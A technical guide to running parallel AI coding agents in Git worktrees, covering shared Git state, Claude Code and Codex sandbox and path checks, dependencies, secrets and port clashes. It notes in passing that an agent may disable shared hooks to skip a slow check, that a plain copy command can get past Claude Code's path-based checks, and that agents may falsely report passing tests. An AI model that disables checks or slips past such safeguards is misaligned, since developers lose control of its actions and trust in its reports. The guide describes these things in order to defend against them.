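The terminal version of Codex has been slower to get this feature. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026*, reports that developers had to script `git worktree add` themselves until OpenAI added code that creates detached worktrees from HEAD or another chosen commit. Vaughan says Codex uses this code when it runs several agents, but in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, Codex's sub-agents all shared one directory. Running `git worktree list` while the agents work will show whether a given version creates separate worktrees for them.

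Claude Code gives a sub-agent its own worktree when the developer asks for one, or every time if the sub-agent's definition file contains `isolation: worktree`. Claude Code locks the worktree with Git while the sub-agent runs. The lock doesn't affect edits, but it stops `git worktree remove` from deleting the directory, so a cleanup in another session can't remove files the sub-agent is using.

An agent working in a worktree can still write to the main checkout if it knows the path. Claude Code therefore blocks its editing tools from changing files in the main checkout and blocks shell commands that run there. It also rejects commands that redirect Git to the main checkout, such as with `git -C`, and commands that are too complicated to check. These checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so they don't stop a `cp` into the main checkout, and blocking that requires permission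 rules or a sandbox.

A worktree made by a tool can also differ from one made by hand. Claude Code and Hermes skip the repository's content filters during checkout, because a filter is a shell command that someone could have planted. The agent may therefore find small placeholders in place of large files if the project uses Git LFS, an extension that stores large files outside the normal history. Running `git lfs pull` in the worktree downloads the real files.

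### Bringing uncommitted edits along

Suppose the developer is halfway through a new page template and wants an agent to write the help page with it. A new worktree won't contain the uncommitted template edits. If the developer copies them over, they mix with the agent's changes, and merging the agent's branch would also bring in the unfinished template.

Sen (2026), in *KISS Sorcar*, describes an open-source coding assistant that solves this with one extra commit. Let M be the developer's current commit, u the unfinished edits and a the agent's work. KISS Sorcar proceeds as follows:

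1. It creates a branch and a worktree at M.
2. It copies u into the worktree and commits it there as a baseline, B. The files in B are M + u. The developer's own files and index stay as they were.
3. The agent works and commits. The files are now M + u + a.
4. To merge, KISS Sorcar cherry-picks only the commits after B. Cherry-picking takes the difference between a commit and its parent and applies it to the current branch. The difference from B is a, so the developer's branch becomes M + a.

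The developer's directory still contains the edits u at this point, so KISS Sorcar sets them aside before the merge and restores them afterwards. A lock on the repository prevents two tasks that finish at the same time from interleaving these steps.

A developer can do much the same by hand. The first block of commands prepares the worktree, and the second brings back the agent's commits:

```
cd ~/shop
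git diff --binary HEAD > /tmp/unfinished.patch
git worktree add -b help-page ../shop-help HEAD
cd ../shop-help
git apply /tmp/unfinished.patch
git add -A
git commit -m "Baseline: unfinished template"
git tag help-baseline
```

```
cd ~/shop
git stash
git cherry-pick help-baseline..help-page
git stash pop
```

The range in the `cherry-pick` command excludes the baseline. `git diff` omits untracked files, so the developer has to copy them before running `git add -A`.

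KISS Sorcar edits the directory directly, without isolating the task, if the directory isn't in a Git repository, the repository has no commits or HEAD is detached. Sen chose this so that a task never fails because of the state of Git, but the agent can lose its isolation when the developer is relying on it. For example, Codex's worktrees start with a detached HEAD, so KISS Sorcar would work directly in any of them that had no branch yet. `claude --worktree` stops with an error outside a Git repository, unless the developer has configured another way to create the directory.

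Cherry-picking also separates the text of the two sets of edits, but one set may still depend on the other. The agent tested the help page with the new template, but the cherry-pick adds only the page to the developer's branch. If the page uses a menu that exists only in the new template, the commit will be broken for everyone else until the developer commits the template too. When a task depends this closely on unfinished edits, it is simpler to commit those edits to their own branch and start the agent's worktree from there.

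## What worktrees still share inside Git

Each worktree has its own files, current branch and index. Most of Git's other records exist only once, in the main checkout's `.git` directory, where every agent's Git commands write to them. An agent can therefore delete another task's branch, take its unfinished edits or change the Git settings used for its commits without ever opening that task's files.

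### What is private and what is shared

A ref is a name that Git stores for a commit, such as a branch or tag. According to Git's worktree manual, worktrees share every ref whose full name starts with `refs/`, except those under `refs/bisect`, `refs/worktree` and `refs/rewritten`. Each worktree has its own copy of refs outside `refs/`, such as HEAD. The full name of the branch `fix-rounding` is `refs/heads/fix-rounding`, so an agent in any worktree can see and change it.

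Git's description of the repository layout covers most of the other records. Two details in the table, the log of HEAD and the sparse-checkout list, come from Git's original design note on worktrees.

| Record | What it holds | Private or shared |
|---|---|---|
| `HEAD` | the current branch or commit | private |
| `index` | the content of the next commit | private |
| `MERGE_HEAD` and similar refs | a merge or other operation in progress | private |
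| `logs/HEAD` | the commits HEAD has pointed to | private |
| `refs/bisect` | progress of a search for the commit that caused a bug | private |
| `info/sparse-checkout` | which tracked files to put in the directory | private |
| `config.worktree` | settings for one worktree, if turned on | private |
| `objects` | all commits and file contents | shared |
| `refs/heads`, `refs/tags` | branches and tags | shared |
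| `refs/remotes` | where the remote's branches were at the last fetch | shared |
| `refs/stash` | edits set aside with `git stash` | shared |
| `config` | the repository's settings | shared by default |
| `hooks` | scripts that Git runs on events such as a commit | shared |
| `info/exclude` | ignore patterns that nobody commits | shared |

For anything else, `git rev-parse --git-path <name>` prints the record's path. In `shop-rounding`, `index` resolves to a path inside `.git/worktrees/shop-rounding`, while `refs/stash` resolves to `/home/dev/shop/.git/refs/stash`.

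Some of this sharing is useful. As soon as an agent commits, the developer can read the result from any worktree, for example with `git show fix-rounding:pricing.py`. The developer can also read a worktree's private refs from other worktrees, so `git branch keep-this worktrees/<name>/HEAD` creates a branch at the latest commit in one of Codex's detached worktrees.

Worktrees share one record of the remote, so a single `git fetch` moves `origin/main` for all of them. If an agent then runs `git diff origin/main` to check its work, lines that a colleague just merged look like lines the agent deleted, and the agent may try to restore them. `git diff --merge-base origin/main` avoids this by comparing with the commit where the branch started.

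### One stash for all agents

When an agent sets edits aside with `git stash`, Git adds them to a list called the stash. Designli's *How Developers Multitask* explains that each stash entry is a commit and that `refs/stash` points to the newest one. All worktrees therefore share one list. According to Git's manual, `stash@{0}` is the latest entry and `stash@{1}` is the one before it. `git stash pop` restores the latest entry and removes it from the list.

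Two agents can swap their work this way:

1. Agent A, in `shop-rounding`, runs `git stash` to see whether a failing test also fails without its edits.
2. Agent B, in `shop-search`, does the same. B's edits are now `stash@{0}`, and A's have become `stash@{1}`.
3. A runs `git stash pop`. Git puts B's search edits into A's worktree and removes them from the list.
4. B runs `git stash pop` and gets A's rounding edits.

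If the edits apply cleanly, Git reports no error and each agent may commit the other's work. If A had run `git stash drop` in step 3, B's edits would have been removed from the stash list without being applied to any worktree. Git prints the hash of a dropped entry, and `git stash apply <hash>` can restore it until Git cleans up unreferenced commits, but someone has to notice the loss first.

Stash conflicts are still possible with worktrees, although GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* claims "zero risk of stash conflicts". Worktrees remove the main reason to stash, which is to free the directory for another task, but agents may still do it out of habit. Some commands also add stash entries themselves. Since Git 2.55, `git checkout -m`, which switches branches while keeping local edits, can save those edits as a stash. The developer's `git stash` and `git stash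 pop` around the help page's cherry-pick, described earlier, also work as intended only if no agent changes the shared stash list in between.

It is safer for agents to commit unfinished work instead:

```
git add -A && git commit -m "WIP: currency argument half done"
git reset --soft HEAD~1      # later, to continue from there
```

The temporary commit is on the agent's own branch, so another agent's `pop` can't take it. The second command removes the commit and leaves its changes staged, and it must run before the agent commits again. A hook that runs the tests may reject half-finished code. If nobody undoes the commit, it ends up in the pull request.

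### Branches that another agent can move or delete

While a branch is checked out in a worktree, `git branch -D` cannot delete it and `git branch -f` cannot move it, whichever directory the command runs in. `git branch -m` can still rename it, which can break a script that uses the old name. Lower-level commands such as `git update-ref` don't check whether a branch is checked out.

The protection also ends when the worktree is removed. Suppose the developer removes `shop-rounding` to save disk space but keeps the `fix-rounding` branch for review the next day. An agent asked to tidy up old branches can now delete that branch. Git deletes the branch's log along with it, and the log of the worktree's HEAD is already gone, so neither of the usual records of the lost commit remains. The commit normally survives for at least two weeks, and `git fsck --lost-found` can find it. Pushing finished branches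 to the remote is a simpler safeguard.

A developer can also restrict what agents run. In Claude Code, rules like these go in the project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git stash *)", "Bash(git branch -D *)", "Bash(git update-ref *)"],
    "ask":  ["Bash(git config *)", "Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Claude Code blocks commands that match the first list and asks the developer before running those that match the second. According to Anthropic, specific `ask` rules like these trigger a prompt even when the sandbox would otherwise let a command run without one.

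The rules match the text of a command, so they are better at preventing accidents than at enforcing a boundary. The list also needs updating as Git changes. Git 2.56 adds `git refs` subcommands that delete, update and rename refs, which a list written a year ago won't include. Alternatively, a separate clone gives the agent its own refs, as in the clone mode of Docker's agent sandboxes.

### Settings, hooks and ignore patterns

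By default, `git config` writes to a file that all worktrees share. If an agent sets `user.email` to label its own commits, the developer's next commit in the main checkout carries the agent's address, unless a more specific setting overrides it. Worktrees also share hooks, so an agent whose commit fails a slow formatting check may edit or disable the hook and stop the check from running in every worktree.

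`info/exclude` is probably the least obvious shared file, and Git only documented it as shared in version 2.55. Suppose the search agent adds `*.csv` there to hide its scratch output. If the discount agent later creates `discount_rates.csv` and runs `git add -A`, Git skips the file without warning. The tests pass in that agent's worktree, where the file exists, and fail for everyone else.

Git can keep separate settings for each worktree:

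```
git config extensions.worktreeConfig true
git config --worktree user.email "rounding-agent@example.com"
```

The first command turns on per-worktree configuration for the whole repository. The second, run inside `shop-rounding`, writes to that worktree's `config.worktree`. Git reads this file after the shared one, so its values take priority. Plain `git config` still changes the shared file, so agents have to pass `--worktree` to change a setting only in their own worktree.

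Compatibility is the main drawback. Older versions of Git refuse to open a repository with this extension, and some agent tools also have trouble with it. In the forum thread *Antigravity agent breaks on Git worktree repos with `extensions.worktreeConfig`*, users of Google's coding agent report failures on Windows and macOS. One user traced the problem to the tool's own Git library and got around it by removing the extension. If only one command needs a different setting, `git -c` applies it without saving it, as in `git -c user.email=... commit`.

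Hooks can also differ between worktrees. If `core.hooksPath` is a relative path to a tracked directory, each worktree runs the hooks from its own branch. An agent can then change its hooks without affecting other worktrees, but it can also weaken the checks on its own commits. Any check that matters should therefore run again on the server before a merge.

### When two commands need the same lock

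To change one of these files, Git creates a second file with `.lock` added to the name, writes the new contents there, and renames it over the original. Git treats an existing lock file as a sign that another command is partway through a change. Each worktree has its own index and so its own `index.lock`, and commits on different branches lock different refs. Agents in separate worktrees should therefore rarely block each other by committing. They are more likely to collide over files that all worktrees share, such as `config`.

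Git waits for some locks before giving up. A 2017 change by Haggerty made it retry a locked ref for 100 milliseconds, and for `packed-refs`, a file that stores many refs together, the default is one second. Git did not retry the lock on `config`, which caused trouble for tools that create several worktrees at once. Thalheim (2026) explains in *config: retry acquiring config.lock* that `git worktree add -b` may write the new branch's upstream to the shared configuration, and when several of these commands run together, some fail to get the lock. The command still creates the worktree and reports success, but the branch has no upstream, so a script that retries only after errors won't catch the problem.

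Thalheim's patch to Git retries for one second. An earlier version on the Git mailing list proposed 100 milliseconds, but Windows' NTFS file system sometimes needed longer. With the patch, commands that set different keys no longer make each other fail. If two commands set the same key, the later value still replaces the earlier one.

Without the patch, it is best to create worktrees one at a time. The commands given earlier also avoid this failure because `--no-track` leaves no upstream to save. `git branch -vv` shows which branches have an upstream.

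After a lock error, an agent should wait a second or two and retry, then report the problem if the error persists. It shouldn't delete the lock file, because if the command that created it is still running, two commands could change the same file at once. A crashed command can leave a lock behind, and the developer can delete it after checking that no Git command is running.

Automatic maintenance runs, which compress the shared object store, can also overlap. Git 2.55 fixed a bug that let several background maintenance processes run on one repository at the same time.

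### Why a sandboxed agent needs the shared directory

A sandbox here is an operating-system limit on which files a command can read or write. An agent whose sandbox allows only the `shop-rounding` directory can't commit, because Git has to write outside the worktree. `git add` stores the file's contents in `~/shop/.git/objects` and updates the index in `~/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-rounding`. `git commit` adds more objects, moves the branch in the shared refs and writes to the logs.

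Even `git log` needs read access. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Sandboxing blocks access to the .git file of a git worktree*, describes a sandbox that blocked the `.git` file linking a worktree to its repository. Git couldn't find the repository, so every Git command failed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have handled write access to the shared `.git` directory differently. In a linked worktree, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code allows writes to that directory, except to `hooks/` and `config`. Both can make Git run a program, so an agent that could change them could plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox, perhaps when the developer next commits. Other tasks' branches and the stash stay writable. Sandboxed commands also can't save a branch's upstream in `config`, so the developer may have to set it.

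OpenAI chose the stricter default for Codex. Its change to the macOS sandbox, *feat: make .git read-only within a writable root*, makes `git commit` fail unless Codex gets permission. According to OpenAI's *linux sandbox* notes, the protection also covers the directory that a worktree's `.git` file points to. This prevents a sandboxed agent from deleting another task's branch, but someone has to approve its commits or make them. That suits a developer who is watching two or three sessions better than one who leaves agents running overnight.

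When a sandboxed Claude Code session starts in a subdirectory, commits can fail with an `index.lock` error. The session lacks write access, so retrying won't help, even though the error looks like a collision with another command.

### Claude Code's checks on an isolated session

Claude Code also checks tool calls before they run. Anthropic documents four checks for a session in a worktree, and they cover any sub-agents that the session starts:

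- **File edits.** The editing tools can't change files in the main checkout.
- **Working directory.** A shell command can't run in the main checkout, or anywhere that Claude Code can't confirm is outside it.
- **Git redirection.** A command can't point Git at the main checkout, whether through an option, an environment variable or a change of directory.
- **Command shape.** Claude Code refuses a command if its text doesn't show that any Git command in it will stay inside the worktree.

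The agent receives a refusal as an error with advice, such as splitting a complicated command into plain ones. Developers can't turn off the last check. Only the working-directory check applies to PowerShell commands.

All four rely on paths and on the text of the command. They don't track which files a shell command writes, so an ordinary copy command can still change the main checkout. The sandbox prevents much of this because, by default, it lets shell commands write only to the session's directory, a temporary directory and the shared `.git`. The developer has to turn the sandbox on, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead.

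The checks are also meant to keep agents out of the main checkout, and Anthropic describes none that protects the shared refs. An agent can delete another task's branch or drop a stash entry without leaving its worktree, so the command rules above are still needed.

Claude Code has its own hooks, which are scripts that run before or after the agent's actions. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that when a session enters a worktree, the variable `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR` still points to the original project directory. A hook that uses this variable to decide where to run tests will test the main checkout and may approve code it hasn't tested. The `cwd` field in the hook's input contains the agent's current directory.

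### Approvals that apply in every worktree

When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic says that choosing this in a worktree saves a rule in the main checkout's `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule applies in the main checkout and every other worktree of the repository, and it remains after the original worktree is deleted. On Windows, and in a few other cases, the rule applies only in the worktree where the developer approved the command.

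Suppose a developer permanently approves an agent's request to run `npm run reset-db` in a throwaway worktree because that worktree uses a test database. An agent on another task can later run the same command without asking, on whichever database its own settings specify. The saved rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox if it fails inside, unless the developer has set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

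Approving each run separately is safer for commands that delete or publish something. Permanent approvals make more sense for commands that are harmless in any worktree, such as a formatter or a test suite that uses no outside services. Removing a worktree doesn't remove its approvals, so the developer has to delete unwanted rules from `settings.local.json` by hand.

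## Supplying packages, caches and environment variables

An agent with its own worktree and permission to run every command it needs can still fail at the first test, because a new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. Suppose the web shop has a Python server and JavaScript for its pages. The new worktree `shop-rounding` includes `pyproject.toml` and `package.json`, which list the packages the shop needs, and two lockfiles, which record the exact version of each package. It doesn't have the installed packages (in `.venv` and `node_modules`), the compiled pages or the `.env` file.

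If nobody supplies packages, caches and environment variables in advance, the agent will probably try to supply them itself. It may install the newest version of a missing package instead of the one in the lockfile, or edit a test that fails because its imports are missing. Missing packages don't always cause an error. If the worktree is inside the repository, Node.js may silently load the main checkout's packages instead.

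### Four ways to supply packages

| Method | Setup time | Extra disk space | If another task upgrades a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh install | longest | a full set of packages | no effect |
| Copy of the main checkout's folder | medium | a full set, or little with copy-on-write | no effect |
| Link to one shared folder | almost none | almost none | the version changes here too |
| Shared store, separate folders | short after the first install | little | no effect |

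In *How to run multiple AI agents in parallel with git worktrees*, Keck-Warren recommends installing packages afresh in each new worktree with one `make` command. This is the easiest method to get right, and the install time matters less if the agent will then work for an hour.

Copying works better for `node_modules` than for a Python virtual environment, the directory that holds one project's packages. A virtual environment contains absolute paths that still point to the original after copying, so a command such as `pytest` may run with the main checkout's packages.

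### How a linked folder fails

Suppose the developer saves time by linking both worktrees to the main checkout's Python packages:

```
ln -s ~/shop/.venv ~/shop-rounding/.venv
ln -s ~/shop/.venv ~/shop-search/.venv
```

The shop uses version 1 of a currency library, here called `moneykit`, which rounds 12.5 cents up to 13. Version 2 rounds halves to the nearest even number, which gives 12.

1. The rounding agent runs `pytest`, and every test passes.
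2. The search agent wants to show price ranges, which only version 2 supports. It runs `uv add "moneykit>=2"`. The package manager uv updates the lockfile in `shop-search` and installs version 2 through the link.
3. The rounding agent runs `pytest` again. One test expects 13 and gets 12.
4. `git diff` shows no change in `shop-rounding` since step 1, so the agent may assume that its own function is wrong and rewrite it to suit version 2. The lockfile on its branch still specifies version 1.

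Before running the tests, `uv run pytest` updates the environment to match the current worktree's lockfile. This reinstalls version 1, so the search agent's tests fail instead.

`UV_PROJECT_ENVIRONMENT`, which sets where uv puts a project's packages, can have the same effect. Astral, the company behind uv, warns in *Configuring projects* that if several projects use the same absolute path, each project's commands overwrite the environment. `uv sync` also removes packages that the current project doesn't need, so it could delete a library that another agent has just added. uv locks the environment during an install, which stops two installs from corrupting it. But the lock ends before the tests run, so another agent could still change the packages during the tests.

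A linked environment can also run the wrong code. If `pyproject.toml` defines a build system, uv installs the shop itself in editable mode, so Python imports it directly from the source directory. The shared environment can hold only one such path. If that path points to `~/shop`, tests in `shop-rounding` may import the main checkout's code and pass regardless of what the agent has written.

*Git Worktree for Parallel AI Development* says packages can be shared while all worktrees have the same lockfile, but recommends separate packages when a task may change it. Lockfile changes are hard to predict with agents, since a task that seems to need one new dependency can end up changing five, so separate package folders are the better default.

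### Shared stores in pnpm and uv

The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a guide to using worktrees with several agents. The guide recommends running `pnpm install` in each worktree, so that each branch has its own `node_modules` and its own package versions. The package files come from one store on the disk.

By default, pnpm fills `node_modules` with hard links, which are extra names for files in the store. The contents take up space only once, but pnpm still has to create thousands of links for each worktree. One line in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` avoids most of this work:

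```
virtualStoreType: global
```

With this setting, `node_modules` contains only symbolic links to package directories that all projects share. According to pnpm's *Global Virtual Store*, pnpm names each of these directories after a hash of the package's dependency graph. Two worktrees therefore share a directory only if they use the same versions of the package and everything it depends on. If the search agent upgrades a library, its link changes without affecting the rounding agent's.

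The setting is still experimental and off by default for projects, because some tools can't handle packages behind symbolic links. An agent should start programs with `pnpm run` or `pnpm exec`, because a package that imports something it doesn't declare may fail to load if the agent runs `node` directly.

pnpm describes both stores as shared writable state, for use only by projects and users that trust each other. This matters when an agent debugs a problem by adding a print statement to an installed library. With the global setting, the edit reaches every worktree that uses the same package directory. With default hard links, it depends on how the editing tool saves. Overwriting the file in place changes the stored copy as well, while replacing it with a new file affects only that worktree. `pnpm patch`, which opens a separate copy of the package for editing, is safer.

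uv works in a similar way for Python. `uv sync` creates a `.venv` next to the worktree's `pyproject.toml` and fills it from a cache that all projects share. According to Astral's *Caching*, several uv commands can safely read and write this cache at once. It should be on the same file system as the worktrees, because otherwise uv has to copy files instead of linking them.

Deleting files from uv's cache by hand is never safe. An agent that runs out of disk space should run `uv cache prune`, which waits up to five minutes for other uv commands to finish. It should not add `--force`, because that skips the wait.

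uv can also keep using an outdated build of a local package. By default, it rebuilds one only if `pyproject.toml`, `setup.py` or `setup.cfg` has changed, or if someone has added or removed a `src` directory. Edits to ordinary Python code take effect anyway in editable mode. But if part of the shop is a C extension, an agent could fix the C code and then test the old compiled version. The extension's `pyproject.toml` can list more files for uv to check:

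```
[tool.uv]
cache-keys = [{ file = "pyproject.toml" }, { file = "src/**/*.c" }]
```

### Build output in Cargo

Compiled code is harder to share than packages because it depends on the branch. Cargo, Rust's build tool, puts its output in a directory called `target`. Each worktree has its own `target` by default, so agents can build at the same time, but each agent compiles every dependency from scratch.

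Some developers set `CARGO_TARGET_DIR` to a single directory for all their projects. This avoids repeated work but causes other problems:

- **Waiting.** Cargo locks the whole build cache while it works, as the Rust Project's *Rework Cargo Build Dir Layout* explains, so one agent's build has to wait for another's.
- **Overwritten programs.** The Rust Project's *User-wide build cache* notes that finished programs from different projects can conflict. Two worktrees of one repository normally build programs with the same names, so the rounding agent could end up running the search agent's version.
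- **Lost output.** `cargo clean` in one worktree deletes the build output of all of them.
- **Repeated rebuilds.** If two agents use different compiler flags, each may force the other to recompile.

Worktrees that share a build record can also produce stale output. According to notes in the Rust Project's source code for Cargo, Cargo compares a source file's modification time with a record of the last build. If the search agent builds last, the shared record may be newer than the rounding agent's latest edit, and Cargo could then skip a build that the rounding agent needs.

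Since version 1.91, Cargo can store intermediate output separately from finished programs, so developers can share only the intermediate output. The finished programs then no longer overwrite each other, but the other problems can remain. Page (2026) writes in *Call for Testing* that the Cargo team doesn't officially endorse sharing the intermediate output directory between workspaces, Cargo's term for projects of one or more packages.

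The Cargo team has merged a first version of finer-grained locking, though two identical builds would still block each other, according to the Rust Blog's *This Development-cycle in Cargo* (2026). The Rust Project's *Cargo cross workspace cache* describes a plan to add a proper shared cache to Cargo's experimental releases in 2026, but a stable version is unlikely that year.

For now, the safest choice is to give each worktree its own `target` directory and use a compiler cache, which saves the results of individual compilations. The Rust Project's *Build cache* suggests sccache, which developers turn on by setting `RUSTC_WRAPPER=sccache`.

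A newer tool supports worktrees more directly. *Introducing mr-boxington* (jdx.dev, 2026) describes a cache that identifies each compilation by its inputs and adjusts for known differences in directory paths, so a new worktree can reuse what another has built. If two agents need the same compilation at once, one runs it and the other waits for the result. Where the file system allows, the tool restores files as copy-on-write clones, which share disk space with the cached files until they are changed. Writing to a clone doesn't change the cached file, whereas writing through a hard link would. Some compilations can't be cached, and bookkeeping makes a first build slightly slower.

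### Copying or generating the `.env` file

Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, such as a database address or a password for an outside service. Many projects keep them in a file named `.env`.

Claude Code can copy ignored files automatically. The developer lists them in a file called `.worktreeinclude` at the top of the project, with the same syntax as `.gitignore`:

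```
.env
.env.local
config/secrets.json
```

Claude Code copies a file only if it matches a pattern in this list and Git ignores it. Patterns that start with `**/` often don't match files inside a directory that is ignored as a whole, so Anthropic recommends naming the directory, as in `vendor/**/config.json`. Claude Code applies the list only to worktrees it creates with Git. Developers who run `git worktree add` manually have to copy the files themselves. If a project replaces Claude Code's worktree creation with its own hook, the hook's script has to copy them.

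Claude Code skills, agents and commands that Git ignores usually don't need to be copied into a worktree. For example, if the worktree has no `.claude/skills` directory, Claude Code loads the project's skills from the main checkout.

If each worktree has its own copy of the environment file and the developer replaces an expired password in the main checkout, agents in existing worktrees keep using the old one. A symbolic link to the original file avoids this, but then an agent that changes a setting also changes it for the developer and the other agents.

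Generating the file is often better. The project tracks a template, `.env.example`, with setting names and harmless defaults, and a script fills in the rest for each task. This takes more work at first, but the worktree receives only the passwords that someone chose to include.

### Variables from the shell

A program also inherits variables from the process that started it. If the developer's shell profile contains `export DATABASE_URL=...`, every agent started from a terminal receives the same database address, whichever worktree it runs in. An agent can change the variable for its own commands without affecting other agents, but has no reason to unless told to.

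Inherited variables can also override a correct `.env` file, because most tools that load these files don't change a variable that already has a value. For example, the `.env` file in `shop-search` might name a test database while the server connects to the database set in the shell profile. `printenv DATABASE_URL` shows the inherited value, and `env -u DATABASE_URL claude` starts Claude Code without it.

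Variables that control package managers and build tools need the same check. An exported `CARGO_TARGET_DIR` or absolute `UV_PROJECT_ENVIRONMENT` makes all worktrees share a directory again. Astral's *configuration files* describes `UV_ENV_FILE` as the location of the settings file that `uv run` loads, so this variable can give every agent the main checkout's `.env`.

If the main checkout's virtual environment is active in the terminal that starts an agent, plain `pytest` uses the main checkout's packages even in a worktree, because activation puts that environment's programs first in the search path. Activation also sets `VIRTUAL_ENV`, but uv ignores it by default and warns if it doesn't match the project's environment. Agents should run `uv run pytest`, and the developer should start them from a terminal with no active environment.

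### What a copied password allows

Copying `.env` also copies its credentials. If both worktrees have the same database address and password, the two agents work on the same data with the same permissions, even though their source files are separate. The search agent might reset the database to get clean test data while the rounding agent is running its tests. Giving each task its own database name prevents this accident, but an agent whose password works for every database can still connect to the wrong one.

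Similarly, an agent with a copied key for an outside payment service can issue refunds if the developer can. Deleting the worktree deletes the file containing the key but doesn't cancel the key. Agents in any worktree can also use login files in the home directory, such as those for cloud services, without copying them, unless a sandbox blocks access.

The most useful precaution is to keep production credentials out of the `.env` file that is copied into worktrees. Test accounts with limited rights are enough for most programming tasks. If a task needs live data, a read-only account is safer than the developer's own.

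### A setup script and a readiness check

A tracked script can do all of this the same way for each task. In outline, `scripts/setup-worktree` for the shop might be:

```
#!/usr/bin/env bash
set -euo pipefail
cd "$(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)"

unset DATABASE_URL UV_PROJECT_ENVIRONMENT UV_ENV_FILE VIRTUAL_ENV

[ -f .env ] || cp .env.example .env
# Set this task's port and database name in .env here.

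uv sync --locked
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
pnpm run build

uv run --locked --env-file .env pytest
test -z "$(git status --porcelain)"

exec "$@"
```

The developer runs it with the agent's command at the end:

```
cd ~/shop-rounding
scripts/setup-worktree claude
```

The `--locked` and `--frozen-lockfile` options make the installation fail if the lockfile is out of date, instead of updating it. The `git status` line stops the script if setup has changed a tracked file or left an untracked one that the agent might commit. The last line starts the agent, which inherits the cleaned-up variables. Because of `set -e`, that line runs only if every earlier step, including the tests, has succeeded.

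A developer who uses `claude --worktree` can't run the script before Claude Code starts. They can create the worktree with Git instead, or ask Claude to run the script first.

If the tests pass before the agent starts, a later failure probably comes from the agent's changes. If a test fails before the agent starts, the fault is in the setup or already on the main branch, and running the same test on the same commit in a working checkout will usually show which. When the main branch has known failures, the developer can list them in the agent's instructions and have the setup script accept them. If the full test suite is slow, a few tests that cover the database and the main packages may be enough.

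Tests can pass in a worktree that isn't ready. They may be running the main checkout's code, as with the linked environment. To rule this out, the developer can put a deliberate error in the worktree's `pricing.py` once and check that the tests fail. Tests also often replace the database or web server with a stand-in, so it is worth starting the shop and loading a page. *Git Worktree for Parallel AI Development* recommends confirming that the application starts before handing the worktree to an agent.

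### Disk space

Worktrees share Git's history, so most of the extra disk space goes to packages and build output. One developer who runs every coding agent in its own worktree reported that seven worktrees of a single repository took up 14.8 GB, including their own `node_modules`, Rust build output and other generated files. A small Python project would need far less.

Rust projects can need much more disk space. Tang's *Why Cargo Ate 45GB Overnight (And How I Fixed It)* describes 45 GB of Cargo output in three worktrees that several agents had used. Cargo's incremental cache speeds up repeated builds, but Cargo doesn't delete old files from it, and each new combination of package, features and build profile added about 700 MB.

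`du -sh ~/shop-*` shows the size of each of the shop's worktrees, though it can overstate the total when files are copy-on-write clones. If space runs short, the developer can delete the build output of an idle worktree and let the next build recreate it. Removing the whole worktree frees more, but it also deletes ignored files that no tool can recreate, such as a hand-edited `.env`.

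## Separating ports, temporary files and databases

The setup script gets one copy of the shop running. A second copy on the same computer may fail to start, or may use the first copy's data, because their settings specify the same port and database name. Díaz and colleagues say teams discover this quickly.

### How a port clash shows

A port is a number the operating system uses to direct incoming network traffic to the right program. Normally only one program can listen on a given port. If the shop listens on port 3000, the developer can open it at `http://localhost:3000`, where `localhost` means the same computer.

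When a second agent starts the shop on the same port, its server usually stops with an error. The developer of wtdev, a tool that assigns ports to worktrees, describes agents killing each other's servers or switching to random ports. An agent that responds to the error by stopping whatever process is using port 3000 could interrupt another agent's tests.

A clash can also cause no error. Playwright, which tests web pages in a real browser, can start the shop before running its tests. According to Playwright's *Web server*, if `reuseExistingServer` is true and a server already answers at the configured address, the tests use that server. The documentation's examples set it to true except on automated build servers, so many projects probably have it enabled on the machines where agents work.

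Suppose the rounding agent's server is running on port 3000, and the search agent accidentally breaks the shopping basket. The search agent's browser tests check the rounding agent's basket, which still works, so the search agent reports that all tests pass.

To prevent this, the test settings can take the port from the worktree's environment and refuse to use an existing server:

```
const address = `http://localhost:${process.env.PORT}`;

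export default defineConfig({
  webServer: {
    command: 'pnpm run start',
    url: address,
    reuseExistingServer: false,
  },
  use: { baseURL: address },
});
```

Playwright now stops with an error if another process is listening on the port. On macOS or Linux, the developer or agent can then check which worktree that process belongs to before ending it:

```
lsof -nP -iTCP:3010 -sTCP:LISTEN    # prints the process ID, say 4711
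lsof -a -p 4711 -d cwd              # prints that process's working directory
```

### Choosing the port numbers

The simplest method gives each worktree a numbered slot with ten ports:

port = 3000 + 10 × slot + service number

The main checkout has slot 0 and ports 3000 to 3009. `shop-rounding` has slot 1 and ports 3010 to 3019, and `shop-search` has slot 2 and ports 3020 to 3029. Within each block, the web server is service 0, and other programs use the remaining numbers. Someone has to keep track of the slots, which is easy with three agents but harder when scripts create the worktrees.

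The operating system can also choose the port. A server set to port 0 gets any free port, so it never clashes with a running server. But the number usually changes at every start, and each program that connects to the server needs the new one. Login services that accept only registered return addresses may also reject an address with the new port.

Some scripts look for a free port and then start the server on it, which is less safe because another program can take the port in between. Piechowski, in *Your Setup Script Should Support Git Worktrees*, calls such a check only a snapshot and recommends that the server still report a port conflict clearly.

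Hashing calculates the port from a name, so nobody has to keep a list. *Why I Built portree* describes a tool that hashes the branch and service names to one of 100 ports starting at 3100. The result is the same after every restart, but two names can get the same port. For n names and m possible ports, the chance of at least one collision is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m) … (1 − (n − 1)/m)

With five worktrees and 100 ports, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 9.7%. If each worktree runs two services that need their own ports, the chance of a collision among the ten rises to 37%. Portree's developer calls collisions rare, which seems optimistic for 100 ports, though the tool resolves them by trying the next port. The configuration in *Elixir Worktree Skill*, a forum post about the Elixir programming language, has no such fallback, but it uses 1,000 ports, so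 five worktrees would collide only about 1% of the time.

| | Fixed slots | Chosen by the operating system | Hashed from a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can worktrees collide? | not if each slot has one owner | no | yes, 9.7% for five in 100 ports |
| Address after a restart | same | usually different | same |
| Extra work | tracking the slots | passing on the new port | handling collisions |

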